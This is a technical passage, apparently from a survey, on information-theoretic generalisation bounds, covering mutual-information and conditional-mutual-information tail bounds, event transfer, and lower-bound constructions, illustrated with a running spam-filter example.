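Squaring and rearranging turns this into an upper limit on $n$. If $n$ is at or above the limit, the supposition must be false. So a sample of size

$$n=\frac{8\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\left(\frac{I}{\delta}+\log\frac2\delta\right)$$

guarantees that $\mathbb P(|G|>\alpha)\le\delta$. This is a single-draw bound.

The term $I/\delta$ is the information in $1/\delta$ runs. The term $\log(2/\delta)$ accounts for selecting one of those runs and a sign, and it also appears in the benchmark for an independent output. The constant is 8 in this formula and 2 in the benchmark because the proof compares the expected maximum with $\alpha/2$ instead of $\alpha$, and squaring that factor of 2 gives the factor of 4.

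### The centring repair again

Xu and Raginsky's version of the proof uses $r\,L_{s_t}(w)$ instead of $g$, without subtracting the population risk. Their bound on the average gap has the same error, but the random sign makes it worse here, because the argument fails even when every rule has the same population risk. If that risk is 0.5, then $r\,L_{s_t}(w)$ is close to $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ depending on $r$, and its standard deviation can stay near 1/2 however many examples there are.

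The centred function $g$ avoids the problem without changing the constants. It also preserves Xu and Raginsky's slightly stronger statement, in which $I$ is the information between $W$ and the list of all the rules' empirical risks, because $g$ depends on the data only through those risks.

### Where the monitor argument loses

For the 20 spam filters, the information term in the proof is 20 times 6.93 nats for the outputs plus 3.69 nats for the choice of run and sign, or 142 nats in all. With 100 emails per filter, the resulting bound on the expected largest gap is 0.84, while the true value is about 0.20.

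Nearly all of the loss arises because the proof counts the information in all 20 words, although the monitor reports only one. The report can take only $1{,}024\times20\times2=40{,}960$ values, so it carries at most 10.6 nats, and putting that figure into the same formula gives 0.23. This shortcut works because the filter has few possible outputs. In general, the monitor may select a run that revealed far more than the average amount about its data, and then counting the full $mI$ need not be wasteful.

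Bassily, Nissim and colleagues avoided this problem in their main theorem by starting from differential privacy. A differentially private algorithm is randomised, and its output distribution barely changes when someone replaces a single example. If someone replaces one email among the 20 training sets, only one of the 20 runs changes, so the combined procedure is as stable as a single run. Mutual information, by contrast, adds up over the runs. The same monitor therefore gives exponentially small tails under differential privacy, but a term $I/\delta$ under a bound on mutual information. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues similarly report that their tails shrink only polynomially when they measure stability by Kullback–Leibler divergence or total variation.

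### When the information term is harmless

If $I\le\delta\log(2/\delta)$, then $I/\delta$ is no larger than the logarithm beside it, and the sample size

$$n=\frac{16\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\log\frac2\delta$$

is sufficient. That is eight times the benchmark for an independent output, and of the same order in both $\alpha$ and $\delta$. Xu and Raginsky state this as a special case of a corollary. For any function $g(n)\ge1$ (unrelated to the $g$ above), if $I\le(g(n)-1)\,\delta\log(2/\delta)$, then it is enough that

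$$\frac{n}{g(n)}\ge\frac{8\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\log\frac2\delta.$$

Setting $g(n)=2$ gives the case above. Setting $g(n)=\sqrt n$ lets the information grow almost as fast as $\sqrt n$, but the sample size rises to $(64\sigma^4/\alpha^4)\log^2(2/\delta)$. The corollary rearranges the theorem to show how fast the information may grow with the sample.

The condition for the benchmark rate is very strict. At $\delta=0.05$ it allows 0.184 nats of mutual information, about a quarter of a bit, for the entire training set. A deterministic filter that chooses between two words satisfies it only if it returns the same word on more than 95% of training sets. At $\delta=0.001$ the limit falls to 0.0076 nats. Randomised algorithms can meet these limits by depending very weakly on the data in every run, but an algorithm that learns much from its data will usually exceed them.

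### Transferring a rare event

The other derivation works with the probability of a large gap directly. An obvious first attempt is to put the indicator of the bad event, which is 1 when $|G|>\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, into the decoupling lemma. Let $p$ be the true probability of the event, and let $\nu$ be its probability when data and output are independent. An indicator is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1/2, so the lemma gives

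$$p\le\nu+\sqrt{I/2}.$$

This bound is correct but nearly useless. More data makes $\nu$ tiny but does not change the second term, so for a fixed $I$ the bound never falls below $\sqrt{I/2}$. The parameter 1/2 is a worst case for indicators and does not reflect that this one is almost always zero under independence.

Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, found a lemma that does use this fact. Measuring information in bits, they prove that

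$$p\le\frac{I+1}{\log_2(1/\nu)}.$$

So an event that is very unlikely under independence is still fairly unlikely under the true distribution if the information is small compared with $\log_2(1/\nu)$.

The proof is short. Suppose that we record only whether the event happened, and discard everything else about the data and the output. By the data-processing inequality for divergences, this cannot increase the divergence between the true joint distribution and the independent one. What remains is the divergence between two coins, one with probability $p$ of heads and one with probability $\nu$:

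$$I\ge p\log\frac p\nu+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\nu}.$$

Expanding the logarithms, the right-hand side equals

$$p\log\frac1\nu+(1-p)\log\frac1{1-\nu}-h(p),$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a coin with bias $p$. The middle term is never negative, and the entropy of a coin is at most one bit. Dropping the middle term and replacing $h(p)$ by one bit gives $p\log_2(1/\nu)\le I+1$, which is the lemma.

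Take a random ten-bit number and a perfect copy of it. If the two were independent, they would agree with probability 1/1,024. Instead they always agree, and their mutual information is 10 bits, so the lemma bounds the probability of agreement by 11/10 when the true value is 1. Bassily, Moran and colleagues also construct a less extreme pair of distributions. In one instance, the event has probability 1/1,024 under one distribution and 1/2 under the other, the divergence is just over 4 bits, and the bound is almost exactly 1/2. So the lemma, as a general statement about events and divergences, leaves little room for improvement in such cases.

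### The tail theorem in bits and in nats

To bound the gap, let the event be $|L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)|>\alpha$. With the 0–1 loss, Hoeffding's inequality gives $\nu\le2e^{-2n\alpha^2}$, and the lemma then yields the theorem of Bassily, Moran and colleagues:

$$\mathbb P(|G|>\alpha)<\frac{I+1}{2n\alpha^2-1}\qquad(I\text{ in bits}).$$

There is a small loss in the units. The exponent $2n\alpha^2$ belongs to a power of $e$, so it is a number of nats. It equals about $2.89\,n\alpha^2$ bits, which the theorem rounds down to $2n\alpha^2$. Working in nats throughout avoids the rounding. The lemma becomes $p\le(I+\log2)/\log(1/\nu)$, the form in which Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2019), in *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error*, quote it, and the tail bound becomes

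$$\mathbb P(|G|>\alpha)\le\frac{I+\log 2}{2n\alpha^2-\log2}\qquad(I\text{ in nats}).$$

For large $n$ this is about 31% smaller than the published version. Comparing the theorem with Xu and Raginsky's requires converting the units first.

The centring problem never comes up in this proof, because the event already compares each rule's empirical risk with its own population risk.

The same lemma transfers any other event that is rare under independence, and for classifiers that always fit their training data perfectly this gives a better rate. A fixed rule with a true error above $\alpha$ labels $n$ random examples correctly with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^n\le e^{-n\alpha}$. Taking "zero training error and true error above $\alpha$" as the event, the lemma gives

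$$\mathbb P(L_\mu(W)>\alpha)\le\frac{I+\log2}{n\alpha}.$$

The required sample size now grows like $1/\alpha$ instead of $1/\alpha^2$, an improvement that Bassily, Moran and colleagues also note.

### Assumptions and constants

Xu and Raginsky assume a sub-Gaussian loss, while Bassily, Moran and colleagues state their theorem for the 0–1 loss and remark that some of their proofs extend to bounded losses. The difference is smaller than it looks. Event transfer needs only a tail bound for each fixed rule, and with a sub-Gaussian loss Hoeffding's inequality supplies $\nu\le2e^{-n\alpha^2/2\sigma^2}$. Asadi, Abbe and Verdú (2018), in *Chaining Mutual Information and Tightening Generalization Bounds*, proved a one-sided bound of this kind for finite collections of sub-Gaussian variables. Written as a sample size, the two-sided version is

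$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\left(\frac{I+\log2}{\delta}+\log2\right).$$

The event-transfer formula has a leading constant of 2, compared with 8 for the monitor argument, so it requires about a quarter as many examples when $I$ is large. When $I$ is close to zero, the monitor's formula can require fewer, because it then depends on $\delta$ only through $\log(2/\delta)$, as the benchmark does, whereas event transfer keeps a term $(\log2)/\delta$ even if the output is independent of the data. For very small $\delta$, the monitor's formula requires fewer examples only when $I$ is below about $(\log2)/3\approx0.23$ nats.

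The term $(\log2)/\delta$ is an artefact of the proof. It appears because the last step replaces the entropy $h(p)$ by a full bit, although the entropy of a coin that rarely lands heads is close to zero. Issa and colleagues skip that step and keep the comparison of the two coins as it stands. Their bound on $p$ is the largest value that satisfies

$$p\log\frac p\nu+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\nu}\le I,$$

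and they show that no bound depending only on $\nu$ and the divergence can be smaller. It has no closed formula, but a sample size does not need one. The left-hand side increases with $p$ once $p$ is above $\nu$, so $p$ cannot exceed $\delta$ if the left-hand side is already at least $I$ at $p=\delta$. At that point it is at least $\delta\log(\delta/\nu)-\delta$, because $(1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)\ge-\delta$. It is therefore enough that

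$$\log\frac1\nu\ge\frac I\delta+\log\frac1\delta+1,$$

and inserting Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\left(\frac I\delta+\log\frac2\delta+1\right).$$

This has the form of Xu and Raginsky's result with the smaller constant. It is below theirs for every $I$ and $\delta$, and when $I=0$ it exceeds the benchmark only by the added 1 in the bracket. If we know only an algorithm's mutual information, I see no reason to prefer the monitor's formula. However, the monitor argument also bounds the expected largest gap over several runs, which event transfer does not do directly.

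### Why both proofs end at $I/\delta$

The two derivations are more alike than they look, since both can start from the Donsker–Varadhan formula. The monitor argument puts a multiple of the gap into it. Event transfer puts in $\beta$ times the indicator of the bad event, which gives

$$p\le\frac{I+\log\big(1+(e^\beta-1)\nu\big)}{\beta}\qquad\text{for every }\beta>0.$$

With $\beta=\log(1/\nu)$, this is the lemma again, with $\log2$ improved slightly to $\log(2-\nu)$. Issa et al. and Asadi et al. both derive it this way.

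The factor $1/\delta$ arises because mutual information is an average over runs. In event transfer, a large gap has probability of about $e^{-n\alpha^2/2\sigma^2}$ under independence, so each failure accounts for roughly $n\alpha^2/2\sigma^2$ nats. If the average is only $I$ nats per run, at most a fraction $I/(n\alpha^2/2\sigma^2)$ of runs can fail, apart from small corrections. Keeping that fraction below $\delta$ requires $n\alpha^2/2\sigma^2$ to be about $I/\delta$. In the monitor argument, $1/\delta$ runs have a total of $I/\delta$ nats, and the calculation allows the one failing run to account for all of them.

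For a deterministic algorithm, the same point can be shown without divergences. The mutual information equals the entropy of the algorithm's output, which is the average of $\log(1/P_W(W))$. By Markov's inequality, this logarithm is at most $I/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. At most $e^{I/\delta}$ rules can be that probable, so a union bound over them gives a sample size that grows with $I/\delta$. Bassily, Moran and colleagues sketch this proof and extend it to randomised algorithms with a lemma that lets the algorithm's randomness be drawn before it receives the data. They also give a proof that applies Markov's inequality to the divergence $D(P_{W|S}\|P_W)$, whose average over training sets is $I$, and then uses a PAC-Bayes bound.

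The role of the average is clearest in an inequality that Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density*, take from the theory of hypothesis testing. The information density $\imath(W,S)$ is the log-likelihood ratio of the joint distribution to the independent one, and its mean is $I$. For any threshold $\gamma$,

$$p\le\mathbb P\big(\imath(W,S)>\gamma\big)+e^\gamma\nu.$$

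To prove this, we split the bad event according to whether the density exceeds $\gamma$. The first term bounds the probability of the part where it does. On the rest, the true probability is at most $e^\gamma$ times the probability under independence.

If we know only the mean of the density, Markov's inequality is the natural way to bound the first term. The density can be negative, but its negative part averages at most $1/e\approx0.37$ nats, so the first term is at most $(I+0.37)/\gamma$. To bring this bound down to $\delta/2$, we set the threshold $\gamma$ to $2(I+0.37)/\delta$. The sample must then be large enough for $\nu$ to offset $e^\gamma$, so the required sample size again includes a term of order $I/\delta$.

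The threshold can be much lower if we know more about the information density than its mean. The spam filter returns each of its 1,024 words equally often, so its information density never exceeds $\log1024$. Setting $\gamma=\log1024$ makes the first term zero, and with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ the inequality requires 531 examples, the same number as the union bound. The sharpest formula above, which uses only the mean, requires about 7,200.

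## Conditional mutual information and its tail bound

The tail bounds so far are useful only if $I(S;W)$ is finite, and with continuous data a single example can make it infinite. Suppose every email has a real-valued score with a continuous distribution. An algorithm ignores 99 of its 100 training emails and returns the score of the first as a threshold. The filter then flags any email that scores at least that high. Because the threshold exactly equals a continuous score in the data, $I(S;W)$ is infinite. Yet the threshold is independent of the other 99 emails, so with a loss in $[0,1]$ the expected gap is at most 0.01. Bu and colleagues' single-example bound does not help, because $I(W;Z_1)$ is infinite too.

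Mutual information reflects how much of the training data someone could reconstruct from the output alone. Steinke and Zakynthinou instead measure how well someone could use the output to recognise the training data in a list of candidates. Identifying which of two emails was in the training data takes one bit, however many digits the email's score has.

### The supersample

The construction draws $2n$ independent examples and arranges them in $n$ pairs, which together form the supersample $\tilde Z$. A fair coin $U_i\in\{0,1\}$ then decides which member of the $i$-th pair goes into the training set. The other member is a "ghost" example that the algorithm never sees. With $n=3$, and with spam defined as any email scoring at least 0.5, one outcome might be:

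| Pair | Example 0 | Example 1 | Coin | Training example | Ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31, not spam | 0.72, spam | 1 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.58, spam | 0.12, not spam | 0 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.91, spam | 0.64, spam | 1 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

The coin flips are independent of the data in the pairs, so the training set has the same distribution as $n$ independent draws from $\mu$. The construction therefore doesn't change the algorithm or its generalisation gap. The ghost samples are used only in the proof and don't have to be collected.

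The conditional mutual information (CMI) of the algorithm is

$$\mathrm{CMI}=I(W;U\mid\tilde Z),\qquad U=(U_1,\dots,U_n).$$

This is the information that the output gives about the coins to someone who can already see all $2n$ examples, averaged over supersamples. The entropy of $n$ fair coins is $n\log2$, so

$$0\le\mathrm{CMI}\le n\log 2,$$

and for three pairs the CMI cannot exceed 2.08 nats.

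Suppose now that an algorithm publishes its training examples from pairs 1 to $k$ and nothing else. With continuous data no two examples coincide, so an observer can look up each published example in the supersample and read off its coin. The observer learns $k$ coins exactly and nothing about the rest, which makes the CMI $k$ bits, or $k\log2$ nats. In the table, publishing the score 0.72 from pair 1 shows that $U_1=1$ and costs one bit. (This count assumes that the positions are fixed in advance. An algorithm that looks at the data before choosing which example to reveal can give away other coins through its choice.)

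Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*, relate the two kinds of information by an identity. The output depends on the supersample and the coins only through the training set, so the chain rule gives

$$I(S;W)=I(W;\tilde Z,U)=I(W;\tilde Z)+I(W;U\mid\tilde Z).$$

CMI is therefore never larger than mutual information. For the algorithm that publishes one score, the infinite part is $I(W;\tilde Z)$, the information about which $2n$ examples were drawn, and CMI leaves it out.

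Haghifam and colleagues also connect CMI to membership attacks, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Low CMI limits how well any such attack can work on the supersample. If CMI is 0.1 nats per pair, Fano's inequality implies that an attacker who sees the output and all the pairs guesses at least 28% of the coins wrong on average.

### The average gap

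The derivation rests on the symmetry of each pair. For a rule $w$, let

$$\Delta_i(w)=\ell(w,\tilde Z_{i,1})-\ell(w,\tilde Z_{i,0})$$

be the difference between its losses on the two members of pair $i$. The ghost's loss minus the training example's loss is $\Delta_i(w)$ if the coin shows 0 and $-\Delta_i(w)$ if it shows 1. Averaging over pairs gives

$$\hat G(w,U)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(1-2U_i)\,\Delta_i(w).$$

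The ghost examples are independent of the output $W$, so their average loss has expectation $\mathbb E[L_\mu(W)]$. Hence $\mathbb E[\hat G(W,U)]=\mathbb E[G]$, where $G$ is the generalisation gap as before.

Next, replace $U$ by a new set of coins $U'$ that is independent of the output. Whatever $w$ is, each term of the sum is now equally likely to be positive or negative. With a loss in $[0,1]$ it lies between $-1/n$ and $1/n$, so it is $1/n$-sub-Gaussian, and the sum of $n$ independent terms is $1/\sqrt n$-sub-Gaussian:

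$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda\hat G(w,U')}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2/2n}.$$

Applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula with the supersample held fixed, and then averaging over supersamples, gives

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E[G]\le\mathrm{CMI}+\frac{\lambda^2}{2n}.$$

Setting $\lambda=\sqrt{2n\,\mathrm{CMI}}$, and repeating the argument with a negative $\lambda$, yields Steinke and Zakynthinou's bound:

$$\big|\mathbb E[L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}}.$$

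The centring error in Xu and Raginsky's proof cannot occur here, because swapping the members of a pair gives $\hat G$ mean zero for every rule. The argument also uses only differences between losses. Steinke and Zakynthinou can therefore allow some unbounded losses, but they must then multiply the CMI by the mean square of the largest difference in loss that any rule could produce on a random pair.

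For a loss in $[0,1]$, Xu and Raginsky's bound is $\sqrt{I(S;W)/2n}$. The CMI bound is twice as large for the same amount of information, because it uses the difference between two losses, which ranges over an interval twice as long as a single loss does. If $\log1024$ is the only limit known on either quantity, the filter that picks one of 1,024 words gets a bound of 0.372 from CMI and 0.186 from mutual information. Haghifam and colleagues describe the CMI bounds as tighter. CMI never exceeds $I(S;W)$, but with these constants the CMI bound is smaller only if CMI is less than a quarter of $I(S;W)$. When the set of possible outputs is finite, they recover the constant by replacing the pair at each position with a larger group of candidates. As the groups grow, the CMI tends to $I(S;W)$ and a refined version of the bound tends to Xu and Raginsky's.

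For algorithms that always fit their training data perfectly, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove a bound without the square root:

$$\mathbb E[L_\mu(W)]\le\frac{\mathrm{CMI}}{n\log2}.$$

The constant is the best possible. On continuous data, an algorithm that memorises its training emails, labels them correctly and labels all others wrongly has a CMI of $n\log2$ and an error rate of 1.

### The squared gap and the tail

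Steinke and Zakynthinou control the probability of a large gap by first bounding the gap's mean square. Given the training set and the output, the ghosts' average loss has mean $L_\mu(W)$, so $G$ is the conditional mean of $\hat G(W,U)$. The square of a mean is at most the mean of the square, so $\mathbb E[G^2]\le\mathbb E[\hat G(W,U)^2]$.

The Donsker–Varadhan formula, now with $\lambda\hat G^2$ in place of $\lambda\hat G$, gives

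$$\lambda\,\mathbb E[\hat G(W,U)^2]\le\mathrm{CMI}+\mathbb E_{\tilde Z}\Big[\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda\hat G(W,U')^2}\big]\Big].$$

The last term contains the exponential of a square, which Hoeffding's estimate does not cover directly. A standard trick removes the square. If $g$ is a standard Gaussian variable, then $\mathbb E[e^{tg}]=e^{t^2/2}$, so

$$e^{\lambda x^2}=\mathbb E_g\big[e^{g\sqrt{2\lambda}\,x}\big].$$

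Put $x=\hat G(w,U')$ and average over the coins first, with $g$ held fixed. The estimate from the previous proof applies with $g\sqrt{2\lambda}$ in place of $\lambda$ and gives at most $e^{\lambda g^2/n}$. Averaging that over $g$ gives

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda\hat G(w,U')^2}\big]\le\frac1{\sqrt{1-2\lambda/n}}\qquad\text{for }0<\lambda<n/2.$$

Writing $v=2\lambda/n$, which can be any number between 0 and 1, the two steps combine to

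$$\mathbb E[G^2]\le\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}-\log(1-v)}{v\,n}.$$

Steinke and Zakynthinou choose $v=2/3$. The numerator becomes $3\,\mathrm{CMI}+\frac32\log3$, and since $\frac32\log3\approx1.65$, this gives the bound in their main theorem:

$$\mathbb E\big[(L_\mu(W)-L_S(W))^2\big]\le\frac{3\,\mathrm{CMI}+2}{n}.$$

The paper's more detailed statement has $\log3$ where the calculation gives $\frac32\log3$, but the main theorem still holds because the rounded constant of 2 is large enough. When CMI is large, a $v$ closer to 1 gives a tighter bound. At 10 nats, the best $v$ reduces the numerator from 32 to about 24.2.

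Markov's inequality, applied to $G^2$, turns this into a tail bound:

$$\mathbb P\big(|L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)|\ge\alpha\big)\le\frac{3\,\mathrm{CMI}+2}{\alpha^2n}.$$

The required sample size is therefore $(3\,\mathrm{CMI}+2)/(\alpha^2\delta)$. The factor of $1/\delta$ replaces the $1/\delta^2$ that came from applying Markov's inequality to the absolute gap.

This is a single-draw bound, but Steinke and Zakynthinou say that it is not a "high probability" bound. For a fixed CMI, the required sample size grows like $1/\delta$ rather than $\log(1/\delta)$. They call this "an inherent limitation of the CMI framework". CMI is an expectation, so an algorithm that memorises its data only on rare runs can have a small CMI.

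The new bound also doesn't always improve on the earlier tail bounds. For large $n$, event transfer bounds the same probability by about $(I(S;W)+\log2)/(2\alpha^2n)$. The coefficient of the information is 1/2 in that bound and 3 in the new one, so when CMI and $I(S;W)$ are both large, the new bound is smaller only if CMI is less than about a sixth of $I(S;W)$. The new bound's main advantage is that it remains finite when $I(S;W)$ is infinite.

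### A learner with infinite mutual information and small CMI

Steinke and Zakynthinou's main illustration is a learner that returns a threshold equal to the lowest score of any spam email in its training set. If spam consists of exactly the emails that score above some cut-off, this rule makes no training errors.

For the three pairs in the table, the learner returns 0.58. What this reveals about the coins depends on the probability of each possible output. The spam scores in the supersample, in ascending order, are 0.58, 0.64, 0.72 and 0.91. The learner returns 0.58 whenever coin 2 selects it, which has probability 1/2. It returns 0.64 when coin 3 selects that email and coin 2 does not select 0.58, which has probability 1/4. If neither email is in the training set, 0.91 must be, because it is paired with 0.64. The learner then returns 0.72 if coin 1 selects it and 0.91 otherwise, so each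 of these outputs has an overall probability of 1/8.

Once the supersample is known, the coins determine the output, so the information equals the entropy of these four outcomes, which is 1.75 bits, or 1.21 nats out of a possible 2.08 nats. The learner outputs only one score, but that score can reveal the outcome of more than one coin. For instance, an output of 0.64 shows that 0.64 was in the training set and that 0.58 was not.

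The same pattern holds for any number of pairs. The $j$-th lowest spam score is the output with probability $2^{-j}$, until the list reaches two emails from one pair, or runs out, and the remaining probability goes to the last possible output. Without such a cut-off the entropy would be

$$\sum_{j\ge1}j\,2^{-j}=2\text{ bits},$$

so the CMI is always below 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, for every sample size and every distribution. (The theorem states the rounder figure of 2 nats.) Yet $I(S;W)$ is infinite when the scores are continuous, and so is the information about a single example. The output exactly equals the score of $Z_i$ with positive probability, which could never happen if the two were independent.

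With 100 training emails, the square-root bound on the expected gap is 0.167. The bound for algorithms with no training errors is 0.02, and the true expected gap is at most 1/101.

The tail bound is far looser. For $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ it requires about 12,300 emails. Applying Markov's inequality to the bound for algorithms with no training errors reduces this to 400. In fact 29 are enough, because the error can exceed 0.1 only if no training email comes from the 10% of all emails just above the true cut-off, which has probability at most $0.9^n$. The actual failure probability falls exponentially, but a bound that depends only on CMI must also hold for every other algorithm with the same CMI.

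### Evaluated CMI

A small change to a learner can greatly increase its CMI. Steinke and Zakynthinou describe another threshold learner, which also makes no training errors but encodes its entire training set in the low-order digits of the threshold. Anyone who knows the code can recover every coin, so the CMI is close to its maximum of $n\log2$. If the threshold otherwise stays just below the lowest spam score, the filter still labels practically every email as before.

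The proofs above use the output only through its losses on the supersample, so the bounds need to count only the information in those losses. Let $\Lambda$ be the table of $2n$ losses $\ell(W,\tilde Z_{i,j})$. The evaluated CMI is

$$\mathrm{eCMI}=I(\Lambda;U\mid\tilde Z).$$

It is at most the CMI, by the data-processing inequality, and can replace CMI in the squared-gap and tail bounds. It is again at most about 2 bits for the learner that hides its data in the digits, if no supersample score lies in the tiny interval where the hidden digits move the threshold.

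Evaluated CMI gives a guarantee only for the loss used in its definition, whereas a bound on CMI covers every loss with values in $[0,1]$. Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced the evaluated version to bring uniform stability into the same framework, since stability is also defined for a particular loss. If replacing one example changes any loss by at most $\gamma$, their argument through evaluated CMI bounds the expected squared gap by a quantity of order $\gamma+1/n$, which is weaker than the $\gamma^2+1/n$ that direct proofs achieve.

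### One pair at a time

Bu and colleagues improved the mutual-information bound by treating the training examples separately, and Haghifam and colleagues do the same with the coins. Let $I^{\tilde Z}(W;U_i)$ be the information about coin $i$ for one particular supersample. Then

$$\big|\mathbb E[G]\big|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{\tilde Z}\sqrt{2\,I^{\tilde Z}(W;U_i)}.$$

The coins are independent, so by the chain rule and the concavity of the square root, as before, this bound is never worse than the original.

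The threshold learner's output always reveals the coin of the lowest spam score, which is 1 bit. It reveals the coin of the next-lowest score half of the time, which is half a bit, and the amounts continue with a quarter of a bit and so on. The square roots of these amounts form a geometric series, and the bound is at most $4.02/n$. This has the correct $1/n$ rate, and with 100 emails it is 0.040 instead of 0.167. The improvement depends on taking the square root before averaging over supersamples. The lowest spam score is equally likely to be in any pair, so after averaging, every coin has the same information, at most $2\log2/n$ nats, and the bound goes back up to 0.167.

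Conditioning on the whole supersample can also loosen the bound, as Zhou and colleagues show with the Gaussian mean. Someone who knows all $2n$ points and the average of the training points can work out which points were used, because different selections almost surely have different averages. The CMI therefore takes its maximum value, $n\log2$, and the information about each coin is the full $\log2$, although the true gap is only $2\sigma^2/n$ in one dimension. Zhou and colleagues instead condition on pair $i$ alone. The other training points then act as noise that obscures the coin's outcome, and with 100 points the information about it falls from 0.693 nats to about 0.0025. They prove that conditioning on less never increases the average information about a coin, so for losses in $[0,1]$ their bound is at least as good when both bounds average the information before taking roots. If the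 roots are taken first, their bound can be worse. For the threshold learner and 100 emails, it is about 0.046, slightly worse than the 0.040 from conditioning on the whole supersample.

Hellström and Durisi (2022), in *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, combine this approach with evaluated CMI by replacing $W$ in Haghifam and colleagues' bound with its two losses on pair $i$. These two numbers are much easier to handle than all the parameters of a model. They also show that the losses never contain more information than the predictions, which never contain more than the output. (With only two possible labels, losses and predictions are equivalent once the true labels are known.) Another of their bounds compares training and population loss by the divergence between two coin-flip distributions instead of by subtraction. When the training loss is zero, this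 bound limits the population loss to twice the average information per pair, with no square root.

Lu and colleagues unify most of these bounds. Their supersample has $n+m$ examples, $n$ for training and $m$ left out. They divide it into $k$ equal blocks and measure the information about which members of each block the algorithm used. Setting $m=k=n$ gives Zhou and colleagues' pairs, while $m=k=1$ gives a single block of $n+1$ examples with one omitted, called a ghost. When the number of possible outputs is finite and $m$ tends to infinity, the scheme gives Xu and Raginsky's bound for $k=1$ and Bu and colleagues' bound for $k=n$. For the mean of $n$ coin flips, larger values of $m$ give tighter bounds. The bound with a single ghost does not shrink with $n$, and for a fair coin it stays near 0.59, because the $n+1$ flips and the mean of the training flips determine whether the omitted flip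 was heads or tails.

For the 0–1 loss, Lu and colleagues also obtain an equality, provided that the order of the training examples does not matter to the algorithm. A single loss from the supersample equals 1 with a probability equal to the expected training error if its example was used for training, and to the expected population error if it was not. The information between this loss and the membership of its example is therefore an exact function of the two error rates. For the filter that picks the best of 1,024 words, with error rates of about 0.34 and 0.5, this information is about 0.013 nats when half of the supersample is used for training. Computing it exactly amounts to knowing the population error, so the equality is mainly useful for showing how loose the other bounds are.

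These refinements apply to the expected gap but not to the tail bound. Hellström and Durisi bound the squared gap using only $m$ of the $n$ pairs, chosen at random. Their bound is $8/m$ times the sum of 2 and the information that the losses on those pairs carry about the $m$ coins. With a single pair, the bound is at least 16, but a squared gap cannot exceed 1. Even if the losses carry no information about the coins, the bound falls below 1 only when $m$ is greater than 16, so a small bound requires using many pairs together.

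## Why rare failures cost so many samples

For a fixed amount of information, every tail bound so far requires a sample size that grows like $1/\delta$. A better proof cannot remove this factor, because some algorithms with low mutual information fail about as often as the bounds allow.

### An algorithm that rarely memorises

Steinke and Zakynthinou describe an algorithm that returns a fixed rule with probability $1-p$ and overfits completely with probability $p$. Suppose the emails have continuous scores and the algorithm, when it overfits, returns the memorising rule from the previous section. That rule is right only on its training emails, so its gap is 1.

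The CMI of this algorithm is easy to compute. The choice between the two outputs does not depend on the data. The fixed rule gives away none of the $n$ coins in the supersample construction, and the memorised training set gives away all of them. On average, therefore,

$$\mathrm{CMI}=(1-p)\cdot0+p\cdot n\log2\ \text{nats}=pn\ \text{bits}.$$

With $p=0.01$ and $n=10{,}000$, the CMI is 100 bits (69.3 nats) out of a possible 10,000 bits. One run in a hundred has a generalisation gap of 1. Steinke and Zakynthinou's tail bound on the probability of such a gap is 2.1%, only about twice the true value.

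A theorem that uses only $n$ and the CMI must hold for this algorithm, so it cannot guarantee a failure probability below 1% for any algorithm with the same $n$ and CMI. In general, the lowest failure probability it can guarantee is $\mathrm{CMI}/n$, with CMI in bits, so guaranteeing a failure probability of $\delta$ takes at least $\mathrm{CMI}/\delta$ examples. With 100 bits and $\delta=0.001$, that is 100,000 examples. For gaps close to 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou's bound requires about 210,000.

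The memorising algorithm says little about ordinary mutual information, which is infinite here for every $p>0$. The spam filter provides a better test, and it also covers smaller gaps. Suppose that the filter returns a fixed word, except that with probability $p$ it returns the best of $k$ useless words. Its mutual information with the training set is then at most $p\log k$ nats. When $k$ is large, and $n$ is much larger than $\log k$, the best word has a gap of about

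$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{2n}}.$$

Hence $\log k\approx2n\alpha^2$, and the filter has a gap of about $\alpha$ with probability at least roughly $I/(2n\alpha^2)$. For the 0–1 loss, the information term in the sharpest sample-size formula from event transfer is $I/(2\alpha^2\delta)$. The filter shows that no formula based on $I$ alone can have a smaller constant in this term.

### A deterministic learner with no training errors

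Both of these algorithms contain a random switch, which anyone who noticed it would remove. But Bassily, Moran and colleagues prove that the factor $1/\delta$ remains even for a deterministic learner with zero training error.

Suppose there are $N$ possible emails, all equally likely and all spam. Before seeing any data, we choose about $4\cdot2^n/n$ random subsets of the emails, each containing half of them. A given subset contains all $n$ training emails with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of subsets that contain them all is about $4/n$. The probability that two or more subsets do is at most about $8/n^2$. For $n\ge4$, at least one subset therefore contains the whole training set with probability between about $2/n$ and $4/n$. (This calculation ignores repeated emails, which the proof justifies by taking $N$ far larger than $4^n$.) These probabilities are averages over the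 random choice of subsets, so some particular choice has at least the average probability of covering the training set, and we fix that choice.

The learner now looks for the first subset on the list that contains all its training emails. If it finds one, it returns the rule that labels emails in that subset as spam and all others as not spam. Otherwise, it labels everything as spam, which is correct. The training error is zero either way. But whenever the learner finds a subset, its rule is wrong on half of all emails, so the gap is at least 1/2 with probability at least $1/n$.

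The learner is deterministic, so its mutual information with the data equals the entropy of its output. Let $p$ be the probability that it finds a subset. In bits, the entropy is at most

$$h(p)+p\log_2\frac{4\cdot2^n}{n}\le1+\frac4n\cdot n=5,$$

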